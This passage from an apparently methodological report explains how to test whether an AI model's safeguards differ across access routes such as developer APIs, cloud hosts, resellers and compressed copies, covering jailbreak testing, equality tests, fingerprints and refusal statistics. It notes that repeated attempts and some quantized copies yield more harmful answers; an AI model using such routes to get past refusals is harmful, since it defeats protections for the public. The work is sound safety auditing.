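OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that UK AISI tested the model's cybersecurity safeguards before its release in April 2026. After six hours of expert work, UK AISI found a jailbreak that obtained forbidden content for every malicious query OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but the version OpenAI gave UK AISI had a configuration problem, so the institute could not verify that the final safeguards worked.

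OpenAI reports that the final configuration blocked every verified high-severity cybersecurity jailbreak from its other outside testing campaigns. That is useful evidence, but it doesn't show whether UK AISI's own jailbreak worked on the released product. The most direct way to find out would have been to retry that jailbreak through an ordinary account after launch.

UK AISI also had a version of GPT-5.5 that refused fewer cybersecurity requests, as did its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The American testers used the launch version and switched to the less restricted one when the launch version refused. This is a reasonable way to measure the model's hacking ability, but it can't show how often an ordinary customer would get the same help.

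Testing through a recognised account can cause a similar problem after release. In August 2026, Amazon began offering eligible Bedrock customers GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards adjusted for defensive security work. A security company that tested the model through this offer could easily underestimate the safeguards other customers face.

Testing can also change how a provider treats an account. OpenAI may move an account with suspicious cybersecurity activity to stricter blocking, and its thresholds vary between products. A tester who sends hundreds of harmful prompts through one account may therefore get more refusals late in the test than early on, and could mistake this for a difference between routes. The tester should shuffle the prompts and repeat some of the early ones at the end. Repeating a sample of the prompts through a new account with no special approval would show whether the original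 account's history or status affected the results.

### Services that treat auditors differently

A company that can recognise an auditor's requests can treat them differently. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that Reuters reported in 2025. Japanese regulators were searching Meta's public library of advertisements for scams. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names the regulators used, repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the scam ads it found. As a result, Meta's advertising looked cleaner to the regulators than it was.

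A company may need to change very few answers to pass a test. Godinot and colleagues consider a test of whether a yes-or-no system approves two groups of people equally often. If the test uses 200 queries for each group, and the gap between their approval rates is one percentage point over the limit, the company can pass by changing two answers.

Auditors can include queries whose ordinary answers they already know. But if 20 of an audit's 400 queries are of this kind, and the company changes 2 answers without being able to tell which queries these are, the auditor would catch it only about 10% of the time. Godinot and colleagues therefore propose that the company answer a much larger set of queries, while cryptography hides which answers the auditor reads. The company would then have to change many more answers to be confident of passing. This method works only if a regulator can make the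 company take part.

Testing a second route requires less cooperation. In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) study companies that provide a special interface for auditors. They prove that an auditor who uses only this interface can't detect a substitute model that passes the test, even with unlimited queries. They propose comparing the interface's answers with those from a source that the company doesn't adjust for the audit, such as the public user interface.

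Even an honest company's answers will not match perfectly, so the auditor needs to know how many mismatches to expect. In the researchers' experiment, the method for matching the two sources was right 94.2% of the time, so an honest company would produce mismatches in 5.8% of cases. By their formula, changing a tenth of the answers would raise this to 14.6%. Using 127 of 750 queries for the comparison, they could detect manipulation 70% of the time.

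For a language model, random variation between answers has the same effect as these matching errors. The tester should measure this variation through ordinary accounts rather than accept the company's figure, because Garcia Bourrée and colleagues also show that a company that can influence the expected number of mismatches can hide its changes among them.

The real cases in these papers concern social media companies, not safety tests of language models. The revised version of Garcia Bourrée and colleagues' paper mentions differences between TikTok's official API and its public interface during the 2024 European elections. Faulty software could also cause such differences, so they don't prove that the company cheated, but they are a reason to check a special testing route against a public one. The check also needs repeating because, as *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) warns,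 a company can change its model after an audit.

### Permission to test

Many safety tests involve requests that a service's terms forbid. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) found that AI companies often claimed to support independent research without making clear which tests they allowed. Researchers risked losing accounts they needed for other work. According to the paper, OpenAI's enforcement was often lax, but researchers can't rely on that when planning a test. If some companies tolerate testing more than others, researchers may choose routes for that reason, and the less tolerant companies' routes will get less scrutiny.

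Testing several routes usually requires permission from several companies. Anthropic says, for example, that customers of Claude Platform on AWS accept AWS's customer agreement as well as Anthropic's commercial terms and usage policy. The maker of a wrapper may have its own terms, and the developer could penalize the maker's account if a tester sends harmful prompts through the product.

The tester should ask each company for written permission that covers the kinds of prompts, the dates and the number of requests. Because asking warns the company that a test is coming, the tester could agree on a period and a maximum number of accounts but identify the accounts only after the test. If a company refuses, the tester should keep its route in the table, mark it as untested and give the reason.

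## Checking that two routes serve the same model

Suppose a model refuses 60% of a set of harmful prompts through its developer's API but only 45% through a cloud host. The host may have weaker filters, but it may also be running something different from what the developer runs. The tester has to check for this before drawing any conclusion about safeguards. There are five main possibilities:

- The host runs another model under the same name.
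- The host has compressed the weights to save money.
- The host uses a different *chat template*, the fixed markers that software puts around the system prompt and the user's message before the model reads them.
- The settings differ, such as the temperature or how much the model reasons before answering.
- The host's hardware or software has a fault.

Users may be at risk in all five cases, so the gap is still worth reporting. But adding a filter wouldn't fix a badly compressed model, and a tester who blames the filter will lead the host to investigate the wrong cause.

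### Faults on some routes and not others

Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip: Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. In August and September 2025, three overlapping faults made some of Claude's answers worse, according to InfoQ's (2025) summary of the company's account. A routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 during the worst hour. Misconfigured TPU servers behind Anthropic's API corrupted output from three models. A compiler bug on TPUs affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

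The routing error, unlike the compiler bug, also affected other companies' platforms, and it lasted longer there. According to a timeline by FAUN.dev, Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September but did not finish the fix on Google's Vertex AI until 16 September and on Amazon Bedrock until 18 September. Someone who compared Anthropic's API with Bedrock between 4 and 18 September could have mistaken this error for a difference in safeguards.

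The developer's status page would not have been a reliable warning. On 12 September, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) reported no ongoing issues, and the company closed the incident on 17 September, a day before the date FAUN.dev gives for Bedrock. Willison (2025) also quotes Anthropic's statement that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. None of these accounts includes measurements of refusals, so the faults' effect on safeguards is unknown.

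A wrapper can have faults of its own. Users complained about Claude Code's quality for six weeks in spring 2026, and Anthropic traced the problem to three changes in the product, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). The API and the weights were unaffected, so a test through the API would have missed the problem.

Models with published weights can also behave differently on different machines. *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies*, a post in ndurner's personal newsletter, reported that security test results for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b sometimes differed by 10 percentage points or more between two combinations of chip and software. This is one person's report, but safeguard tests depend on this kind of result.

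### What compression does to refusals

*Quantization* means storing each weight with fewer bits. A 4-bit copy rounds every weight to one of sixteen values, so it is about a quarter of the original model's size and cheaper to run. Hosts and hobbyists often check whether such a copy still gives good answers, but may not check whether it still refuses the same requests.

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compared 45 compressed copies of six small models with less compressed versions. In nine copies, refusals of harmful requests fell by at least 10 percentage points, while a standard measure of text quality rose or fell by no more than 2 points. The largest drop in refusals was 68 points, in a copy of Llama 3.2 1B. Seven of the nine copies were made with two popular methods, AWQ and GPTQ. With Q4_K_M, another common 4-bit format, the refusal rate as judged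 by a language model changed by at most 3 points.

Compression can also make a model refuse more. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, gave 400 jailbreak prompts to the original Llama 3.2 3B and to a 4-bit copy. The original complied with 45.0% and the copy with 34.8%. The copy also refused more harmless requests that were written like jailbreaks, so it wasn't better at recognising harm. Qwen2.5 3B became less safe in a different test, in which Kaya supplied the first few words of a compliant answer. Its 4-bit copy continued into harmful content 24.2% of the time, compared with 18.0% for the original. A third model showed no significant change in either test.

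Kadadekar also tested Llama 3.2 3B and found that the AWQ and GPTQ copies refused 21 to 23 points less often. The two studies used different compression methods and prompts, so they don't contradict each other. But they show that a tester who knows only the model's name and the number of bits can't predict even whether a compressed copy will refuse more or less often.

Rounding adds a small error to every weight. When Kaya shuffled these errors, keeping their size but destroying their pattern, the average effect on refusals was close to zero. Reversing the errors reversed the effect. The change in refusals therefore likely depends on the particular errors that a compression method makes in a particular model.

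Kaya found no significant change at 8 bits in how often any of the three models gave harmful answers. The largest model in either study had about 7 billion weights, far fewer than the models that most cloud customers use. Larger models may be less sensitive, but neither study tested any.

### Model Equality Testing

A tester can rarely see what a host is running, but can compare the host's answers with those from a trusted source. That source can be a copy on the tester's own computer if the model's weights are published, but has to be the developer's API if the model is private.

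Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this comparison into a statistical test. It works as follows:

1. Send the same prompts through both routes with the same settings, several times each, and save the answers.
2. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, calculate a similarity: the share of positions at which both have the same character. This is a simple *string kernel*, a function that scores how alike two texts are.
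3. Average the similarities within route A, within route B and between the routes, and calculate D = (average within A) + (average within B) − 2 × (average between A and B).
4. Pool the answers, assign them to two groups at random, and calculate D again. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of random divisions that give a D at least as large as the real one.

If both routes serve the same model, answers from different routes should be as similar to each other as answers from the same route, so D should be close to zero. A large D means that answers resemble others from their own route more closely than those from the other route. This procedure is a permutation test, in which the random divisions show how large D can get by chance.

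In a toy example, one prompt asks for a colour, and each route answers it three times. Route A gives "grey", "grey" and "gray". Route B gives "blue", "blue" and "grey". "Grey" and "gray" have the same letter in three of four positions, so their similarity is 0.75. "Blue" doesn't match either word in any position, so its similarity to both is 0.

| Comparison | Similarities of the pairs | Average |
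| --- | --- | --- |
| Within route A | 1, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.833 |
| Within route B | 1, 0, 0 | 0.333 |
| Between the routes | 1, 1, 0.75 and six zeros | 0.306 |

D is therefore 0.833 + 0.333 − 2 × 0.306, or about 0.56. Of the 20 ways to divide the six answers between two routes with three each, 8 give a D at least this large. The p-value is 8/20 = 0.4, so chance could easily explain the difference. Three answers per route can never reach the usual threshold of 0.05. Swapping the two routes' answers gives the same D, so even if the routes had no answer in common, the p-value would be at least 2/20 = 0.1.

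The kernel compares each position separately, so it can miss some differences between routes. Suppose route A answers "ab" half the time and "cd" half the time, while route B answers "ad" or "cb" equally often. At each position, every letter is as common on route A as on route B, so D will average zero even though the routes never give the same answer. Gao and colleagues accept this weakness because kernels that can detect every difference need many more samples.

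#### How many samples the test needs

Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves. They used 25 prompts that asked the model to continue a Wikipedia snippet, and collected 250 answers from each source, an average of 10 per prompt. The test's median power, its chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4% against compressed and watermarked models. It was much weaker at distinguishing 32-bit from 16-bit weights. It detected every swap between different models except within the Llama family, where it detected only about three-quarters of swaps between some closely related models.

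They then tested 31 commercial endpoints in summer 2024, each one host's version of one of four Llama models. To be fair to the hosts, they flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of Meta's published weights. They flagged 11 of the 31. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

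Results could depend on the prompts. Groq's version of Llama 3.1 8B passed on Wikipedia prompts and general instructions but failed on programming tasks. Together.ai disclosed that it used quantization and still passed every test, so a pass does not prove that a host runs the weights at full precision. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together.ai and states that no host saw the results before publication.

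#### Why the test raises false alarms about substitution

Model Equality Testing flags anything that changes a model's answers, including a system prompt. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried it on five models under six combinations of role prompts, temperatures and added documents. The test flagged 29 of 30 trials, even though the model was the right one every time. The reference answers came from different settings, so the test was correct that the answers had changed, but it would have been wrong to conclude that someone had swapped the model.

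The test therefore works well for comparing two APIs whose settings the tester controls, but poorly for comparing an API with a consumer app, because the app's own instructions will almost always cause the test to report a difference.

### Fingerprints

A *fingerprint* is a pattern of answers that identifies a model and ideally stays the same when the system prompt or temperature changes. Testers use fingerprints to find out which model is answering, rather than whether anything has changed.

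#### Facts at the edge of a model's knowledge

Fang and colleagues' method, KBF, relies on questions about obscure facts. One model answers each question the same way every time, even if wrongly, while other models give different answers. For example, GPT-5.4 consistently gives the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane as 126 °C. These questions are harder than asking for the boiling point of water, which most models get right, but easier than questions about truly obscure substances, which hardly any model can answer consistently.

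The tester asks the trusted route to propose such facts and keeps the ones it gives consistent answers about. The tester then repeats the questions to measure how often the model disagrees with its earlier answers, and sets an upper limit on that rate with 99% confidence. Finally, the tester asks the other route the same questions and uses a binomial test to check whether it disagrees more often than the limit allows.

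Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave different answers when asked again on 1.3% of its 224 questions. Endpoints sold as this model on six reseller platforms gave answers that differed from the model's on 2.2% to 43.8% of the questions. Fang and colleagues flagged the two endpoints with the highest rates, 13.4% and 43.8%, and accepted the other four, which were at 5.4% or below.

In a controlled comparison of 16 models, KBF detected all 155 substitutions that would save a reseller money or at least not raise its price tier. It raised no false alarms in 16 trials where the model was the one claimed, or in 30 more with changed prompts and settings. Across eleven reseller platforms, it flagged 12 of 42 endpoints, 10 of which claimed to be Claude models. The paper's abstract gives 7 of 28, which covers only six of the platforms. Seven platforms sold Claude Opus 4.6 at two prices, and KBF flagged the cheaper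 version on five of them and the more expensive version on one.

Fang and colleagues also used KBF to check Claude Sonnet 4.6 through five provider routes, including Bedrock, and all five passed. This is useful evidence that the routes served the same model, but it doesn't show that they served it identically. In tests of two other models, nine hosts running compressed copies also passed. This tolerance for compression keeps honest hosts from being wrongly flagged, but it means KBF can miss a change that affects refusals. A tester comparing safeguards should therefore also run an equality test wherever the settings can be matched.

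#### One-word answers

Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, identified models by their one-word answers to questions such as "Name a smell". Many models choose "lavender", but a model that answers "petrichor" tends to do so again. Parikh collected at least eight answers from each of 94 models to almost every one of 96 such questions, and calculated how likely each model was to give a new set of answers.

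The estimated probability that a model will give a particular answer is (n + 0.1) / (N + 0.1V), where n is how often the model gave that answer before, N is how many answers it gave to the question, and V is one more than the number of different answers all the models gave. Suppose V is 5, and model A said "petrichor" in 6 of 8 answers while model B said it in none of 8. The probabilities are 6.1/8.5 and 0.1/8.5, so A is an estimated 61 times as likely as B to say it. The added 0.1 keeps one unexpected answer from ruling a model out. Multiplying the probabilities across 40 questions identified the exact model 92.5% of the time. A system prompt lowered accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points.

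Parikh then tested 96 endpoints of 13 models with published weights through OpenRouter, for $7.20 in total. Of these, 92 matched the model they claimed to be. The other four show how varied the causes of a mismatch can be:

| Claimed model | Closest match | Probable explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Gemma 4 31B | Another company's model |
| Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2 | The right model with reasoning turned off |
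| Mistral Small 3.2 | A later Mistral Small | Unresolved |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen 3.8 27B | Unresolved |

There is strong evidence that an endpoint listed as Llama 4 Maverick was serving a different model. Two of its three answers gave the model's name as Gemma 4, and the token counts billed for three test messages exactly matched Gemma's. Tokens are the pieces a model splits text into, and different models split the same text differently. The provider replied that it was serving Meta's official release but didn't explain the token counts. OpenRouter reproduced the counts in its own records, and the endpoint later disappeared from OpenRouter's list.

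When Parikh let OpenRouter choose the host, 4 of 10 requests for Llama 4 Maverick returned the same token counts as the endpoint that served Gemma. A safety test of Llama 4 Maverick that day could have counted refusals from Gemma, another company's model. Testers who use a routing service should specify the host and turn off automatic switching.

The Mistral mismatch was on the developer's own API, so even an official route isn't necessarily a reliable reference. Parikh could not tell whether Mistral had served a newer model under the old name or a fixed instruction had changed the answers.

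Testers can also detect hidden instructions from the bill, because companies usually charge for every token the model reads. A one-line question was billed as 1,247 input tokens on Grok 4.7 and 12 on GPT-4o. Among hosts of published weights, 19 of 95 endpoints charged for more tokens than other hosts of the same model. Fifteen of those 19 still matched the claimed model, so they were probably adding text or using a different chat template. This method can miss hidden text, since five models gave the correct date although the bill included no tokens for it.

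Reasoning settings differed too. Eleven of 15 endpoints for DeepSeek V4 Flash reasoned on nearly every request, three never did, and one did on 38% of requests. A fingerprint may match all 15, but the model might not refuse the same requests with and without reasoning.

### Error rates on known substitutions

In their study of resellers, Zhang and colleagues built six endpoints to find out how often these checks fail. Three served the advertised model. The other three substituted a small open model for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and DeepSeek's ordinary chat model for its reasoning model. The researchers tried Model Equality Testing and LLMmap on these endpoints. LLMmap is a fingerprinting tool that sends specially written questions and finds the known model with the most similar answers.

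| Method | Substitutions missed | Honest endpoints wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model Equality Testing | 18.67% | 4.67% |
| LLMmap | 5.00% | 3.00% |

These rates may not hold elsewhere. Fang and colleagues found that LLMmap wrongly flagged 5 of 16 endpoints serving the advertised model, and 19 of 30 when prompts and settings changed. Zhang and colleagues tested only three kinds of substitution. If a reseller sent only a tenth of its requests to a cheaper model, that substitution would be harder to detect than any of the three.

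LLMmap matched 11 of 24 real endpoints from three resellers to a model other than the one claimed. Four of the 11 matched another developer's model, and seven matched a relative of the claimed model, such as GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini. Another three endpoints matched the claimed model but were unusually far from the official version.

LLMmap can also be wrong about which model has replaced the claimed one. At two resellers, it matched GPT-5 to GLM-4-9B, a model with only 9 billion weights, yet these endpoints scored 2 to 8 points below the real GPT-5 on competition mathematics. Such a small model is unlikely to score that high, so LLMmap probably misidentified the substitute, or the resellers used GLM for only some requests. The mismatch is a good reason to distrust the endpoints, but it doesn't establish what they were running.

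### What a pass means

A pass means that the test detected no difference on those prompts at that time. A compressed or substituted model can pass by chance, and a reseller that recognises the test questions could send only those to the real model. Models also change over time. When Fang and colleagues repeated their test on 11 endpoints after about six months, ten still matched their earlier answers. The exception was GLM-5, whose rate of disagreement with its earlier answers had risen from 4.2% to 16.5%.

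Passing a fingerprint test also does not show that two routes have the same safeguards. A host's filter may act only on harmful requests, so questions about colours or boiling points would never trigger it. In the Kimi K2.6 comparison, Moonshot's own API blocked answers that the same servers produced through a proxy, so a fingerprint made from harmless questions would probably have matched on both routes.

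If an equality test finds a difference on harmful prompts but not on harmless ones, the cause may be something other than a filter. One reseller's version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, studied by Zhang and colleagues, passed the test on mathematics and science questions but failed it on both collections of harmful requests. A filter would produce this pattern, but so could the reduced reasoning that Zhang and colleagues suspect, which would also explain the endpoint's poor answers to harmless medical questions. The harmless prompts should therefore cover several kinds of task and include some that resemble the harmful prompts in length, subject and style.

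## Telling a real difference from random variation

A language model may refuse a prompt and then answer it a minute later on the same access route. If a tester sends each prompt once through each of two routes, some of the responses will differ even if the routes are identical. The tester therefore has to know how much responses vary on a single route before attributing any difference to the choice of route.

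### Why the same prompt gets different responses

Much of the variation is deliberate. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. If a response has a 90% chance of opening with an apology and a 10% chance of opening with "Sure", about one request in ten may get an answer. Lowering the temperature makes the most likely tokens even more likely, and at temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely one.

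Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion weights, five times at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. Over all 20 attempts, 18% to 28% of prompts got more than one label, depending on the model. The table shows the share that got more than one label within five attempts at the same temperature:

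| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

Requests for copyrighted text were especially unstable, while the 15 prompts about self-harm were very stable. The amount of random variation therefore depends on the prompts as well as the model, so a tester can't just reuse Larsen's figures. Larsen also tested no larger models, which may be more or less stable.

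#### Variation at temperature 0

Even at temperature 0, which should make responses repeatable, a model often gives different responses to the same prompt. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to servers processing many users' requests together in batches. Batching can change the order in which numbers are added, and because computers round after each addition, the order can change the total. For example, adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10^20 from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

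The batch size, which depends on how busy the server is, can change the order of the additions. Users can't see or control this. The effect on each number is usually tiny, but if two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the response builds on that token. In Larsen's tests at temperature 0, Llama gave exactly the same text all five times for 73% of prompts, and Qwen2.5 for only 18%.

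Few of these changes turn a refusal into an answer. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, ran three small models at temperature 0 with different batches. Automatic scoring found a changed label in 0.51% of the safety tests. Kadadekar then read 63 of the changed cases and found a real change of behaviour in only 17. Many of the others were reworded refusals. This correction lowers the estimated rate to about 0.16%.

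That is far below Larsen's 5% to 12%, partly because Larsen counted a prompt if any of five attempts got a different label, even if the label only changed from refusal to partial answer.

Kadadekar also reran 55 of the unstable cases on both the standard software and software that keeps the order of the additions fixed. On the standard software, 22 changed label again, while with the fixed order, neither the labels nor the text changed. This is strong evidence that batching caused the changes, at least on the one combination of chip and software that Kadadekar used.

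A host could remove this source of variation, but its service would be slower. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), the fixed order slows SGLang, a program for running models, by about 34% on average. Thinking Machines Lab had reported a slowdown of 61.5%. Few commercial hosts are likely to accept such a slowdown for all their customers, so testers should expect some variation at temperature 0 on most routes.

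#### Filters near a threshold

A filter typically gives each text a score and blocks it if the score passes a threshold. Text that scores far from the threshold gets the same decision every time, but near the threshold a slight change in the score can reverse the decision. A filter that reads the model's output also scores a different text each time.

Donoher (2025), in *Updates to content filtering?*, a post on Microsoft's forum, reports that Azure's filter blocked the same prompt about 60% of the time for suspected self-harm. Donoher's company was using GPT-4 on Azure to convert incident reports into structured data, and some of the reports described injuries.

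Trained refusals can show the same pattern. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* tested GPT-4.1 with requests to repeat Wikipedia articles, and sent four of these requests 100 times each. The model explicitly refused "History of abortion" 100 times, "Abortion" 88 times, "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times and the harmless control, "Skilled worker", 0 times. A single request would have been enough for "History of abortion" and "Skilled worker", but could easily have been misleading about the other two.

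### Why unanimous repeats fail

Monocle, the censorship tool, counted a result only if every repeat agreed. With a language model, this rule discards the prompts on which routes are most likely to differ. If a route refuses a prompt 90% of the time, it has a 59% chance (0.9^5) of refusing all five repeats, so the tester would discard the prompt as inconsistent the other 41% of the time. Adding repeats makes this worse, because the chance of ten refusals in a row is only 35%.

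Suppose a second route refuses the same prompt 60% of the time. The rule registers a difference only if the first route refuses all five times and the second answers all five times, which has a probability of 0.59 × 0.4⁵, or about 0.6%. The rule would therefore almost always miss a gap of 30 percentage points. It reliably detects a difference only when one route almost always refuses a prompt and another almost always answers it.

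Taking the majority of several responses loses information too, since the majority is a refusal on both of these routes. Larsen recommends one to ten responses per prompt, depending on the temperature, but that is for finding a prompt's usual label. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the majority 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.0. Someone comparing routes should keep the refusal rate for each prompt instead of a single label.

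The 41% also matters for security because it is the chance that someone who asks five times gets at least one answer. In Larsen's data, 454 of the 3,504 combinations of prompt and model produced at least one full answer. For half of these 454, someone repeating the prompt could expect a full answer within about two attempts.

Two routes with the same average rate can differ greatly in how many harmful prompts they answer for a user who keeps trying. Suppose route A always answers the same 10% of harmful prompts and refuses the rest, while route B has a 10% chance of answering any harmful prompt on each attempt. A test with one attempt per prompt gives about 10% for both. With five attempts per prompt, a user gets answers to 10% of the prompts on route A and about 41% on route B. A tester looking for the least protected route should report both the average rate and the share of prompts that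 got a harmful answer within a fixed number of attempts.

### The same-route control

Suppose a test has 100 harmful prompts. A model always responds the same way to 80 of them and is equally likely to refuse or answer each of the other 20. A tester sends all 100 once through each of two identical routes. The two responses to each of those 20 prompts will differ half the time, so the routes will disagree on about 10 prompts. The tester could easily report, mistakenly, that the routes treat a tenth of harmful prompts differently.

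A *same-route control* keeps testers from mistaking random variation for a difference between routes. The tester sends the same prompts through one route twice and counts how many get different results. If 10 prompts get different results across two runs of the same route, and 11 do across two different routes, there is no evidence that the routes differ.

The control, which measures how often two responses from the same route disagree, should cover both routes, because one may be less stable than the other. Let p be the chance that route A refuses a particular prompt and q the chance that route B does. With one response from each, the routes disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two responses from route A disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and two from route B with probability 2q(1 − q). Subtracting the average of these two probabilities from the probability that the routes disagree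 leaves (p − q)².

With p = 0.9 and q = 0.6, the two routes disagree 42% of the time. Two runs through route A disagree 18% of the time and two runs through route B 48%, for an average of 33%. The difference between 42% and 33% is 0.09, the square of the 0.3 gap between p and q. A tester who used only route A as the control would compare 42% with 18% and greatly exaggerate the effect of the route. A tester who used only route B would find more disagreement within route B than between the routes, and might conclude that the routes were the same.

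### The web apps and APIs again

Random disagreements between identical routes should also split about evenly. If the two routes disagree on 10 prompts, each should be stricter on about five. An exact *sign test* excludes the prompts on which the routes agree, treats the rest as tosses of a fair coin, and calculates the chance of a split at least as uneven as the observed one, in either direction.

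Lipphardt and colleagues compared web apps with APIs in *Dual Standards*, and their published counts are enough for this test. They tested whether the answers differed in length, but give no significance test for whether one route was more moderated. In the table, the rows for DeBERTa, their own classifier, count the pairs in which it flagged only one of the two responses:

| Model and judge | Web app more moderated | API more moderated | p-value |
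| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini, human annotators | 6 | 4 | 0.75 |
| Gemini, GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 0.12 |
| Gemini, Claude Haiku | 42 | 6 | 0.0000001 |
| Gemini, DeBERTa | 4 | 15 | 0.02 |
| ChatGPT, human annotators | 3 | 1 | 0.63 |
| ChatGPT, GPT-4o | 18 | 13 | 0.47 |
| ChatGPT, Claude Haiku | 78 | 5 | Below 0.0000001 |
| ChatGPT, DeBERTa | 60 | 0 | Below 0.0000001 |

At the usual threshold of 0.05, the human annotators' and GPT-4o's labels show no significant difference for either model. Claude Haiku's labels show a clearly significant difference for both. DeBERTa's labels also show a significant difference for both, in the same direction as Claude Haiku's for ChatGPT but in the opposite direction for Gemini. The conclusion about whether the web apps are stricter therefore depends on which judge is used.

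The human annotators' results don't show that the routes are the same, either. The annotators saw a difference in only four ChatGPT pairs, and even a 4–0 split would have had a p-value of 0.125.

A tiny p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation, but something other than the route could have caused the difference. The test assumes that a judge would favour neither side if the routes were identical. This might not hold for Claude Haiku, since each response came with a label that may have named the interface. Lipphardt and colleagues could check by giving Haiku two API responses to the same statement, with one labelled as coming from the web app. If Haiku still chose the response with the web app label far more often, the label would explain at least part of the result.

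### Judge error

A judge can add random variation of its own. At temperature 0, Qwen2.5 gave Larsen five identical responses to each of 154 prompts, but the Claude judge labeled the identical responses inconsistently for nine of these prompts. For Llama, this happened with only one of 643 prompts, so a judge's error rate on one model's responses may not apply to another's. Larsen ran the judge at temperature 1.0, which probably contributed to the inconsistent labels.

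Judges also use different thresholds, especially when deciding whether an answer is harmful. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, had two models judge responses from 21 others. The judges' figures for how often each model refused harmless prompts were almost perfectly correlated, at 0.990, but their figures for how often each model gave harmful answers had a correlation of only 0.356. One judge found harmful answers from Llama 3.1 8B on 0.11% of toxic prompts and the other on 1.12%. If a tester used a different judge for each route, two identical routes could appear to differ tenfold.

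The two judges disagreed most about responses that gave indirect help or combined help with a disclaimer. To find out which judge was more reliable, one author labelled 50 responses on which they had disagreed, and reports agreeing with one judge on 47 and the other on 41. These figures can't be right. When two judges give different labels, a person can agree with at most one of them, so the two counts can't add up to more than 50.

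A judge's high accuracy on its own test data is weak evidence that it will be accurate on other data. Lipphardt and colleagues report that DeBERTa was 98.7% accurate on its test set. In *Dual Standards*, it matched the human annotators on only 62% of the Gemini pairs and 59% of the ChatGPT pairs. The language-model judges did no better. Cohen's kappa measures agreement, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Kappa with the human annotators was 0.18 for GPT-4o on the Gemini pairs and 0.04 for Claude Haiku on the ChatGPT pairs.

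### A procedure for comparing routes

A tester can avoid most of these problems with the following procedure:

1. Write the harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones that resemble them. Decide in advance what counts as a harmful answer and how large a difference would matter.
2. Send every prompt through every route several times, with the same settings where the routes allow it.
3. Work in rounds. In each round, send each prompt once through each route, in random order. Spread the rounds over different hours and days.
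4. Classify error codes and marked refusals automatically. Remove anything that identifies the route from the other responses, shuffle them, and have the same judge label them all.
5. Calculate each prompt's rate on each route, and compare the routes prompt by prompt.
6. Read the responses to every prompt on which the routes seem to differ, and to a random sample of the others.

The rounds keep changes over time from looking like differences between routes. If someone tests one route on Monday and another on Thursday, a filter update on Wednesday could produce a large gap between identical routes. A busy server could also produce a gap, though a much smaller one, by changing the batch size. The rounds also provide the same-route control without extra requests, because the tester can compare a route's odd-numbered rounds with its even-numbered ones.

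The harmless prompts show whether a difference is specific to harmful requests. In Kadadekar's test of three models, automatically scored labels changed more often on safety prompts (0.51%) than on harmless ones (0.14%). In a larger test of 15 models, the rates were about equal. Without the harmless prompts, Kadadekar could have mistaken general instability for a weakness in safeguards.

A web app's answers may have headings, links or a standard closing line that reveal where they came from. To blind the judge, the tester should remove these where possible but leave warnings and missing details unchanged, since they may be the effect under study. Judging one response at a time also helps. In one of Kadadekar's experiments, the judge received only the prompt and the response, not the conditions that had produced it.

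Rereading the responses where the routes disagree takes little work, because routes that share weights should disagree on few prompts. It is worthwhile because Kadadekar found that 46 of the 63 apparent changes were scoring errors. But if the tester rereads only the disagreements, corrections can only shrink the difference between the routes. Rereading a random sample of agreements as well shows whether the judge has also missed real differences.

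#### Keeping each prompt's responses together

Ten responses to one prompt usually provide less evidence than ten independent responses because they tend to be similar. The formula for the effective number of routes also gives the equivalent number of independent responses, with k as the number of responses per prompt and r as the correlation between them. Most prompts in Larsen's study got the same label every time, so r is probably high in tests like this. If r is 0.8, ten responses to a prompt are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. A tester who sends 60 prompts ten times each would then have 600 responses, equivalent to about 73 independent ones for estimating an average.

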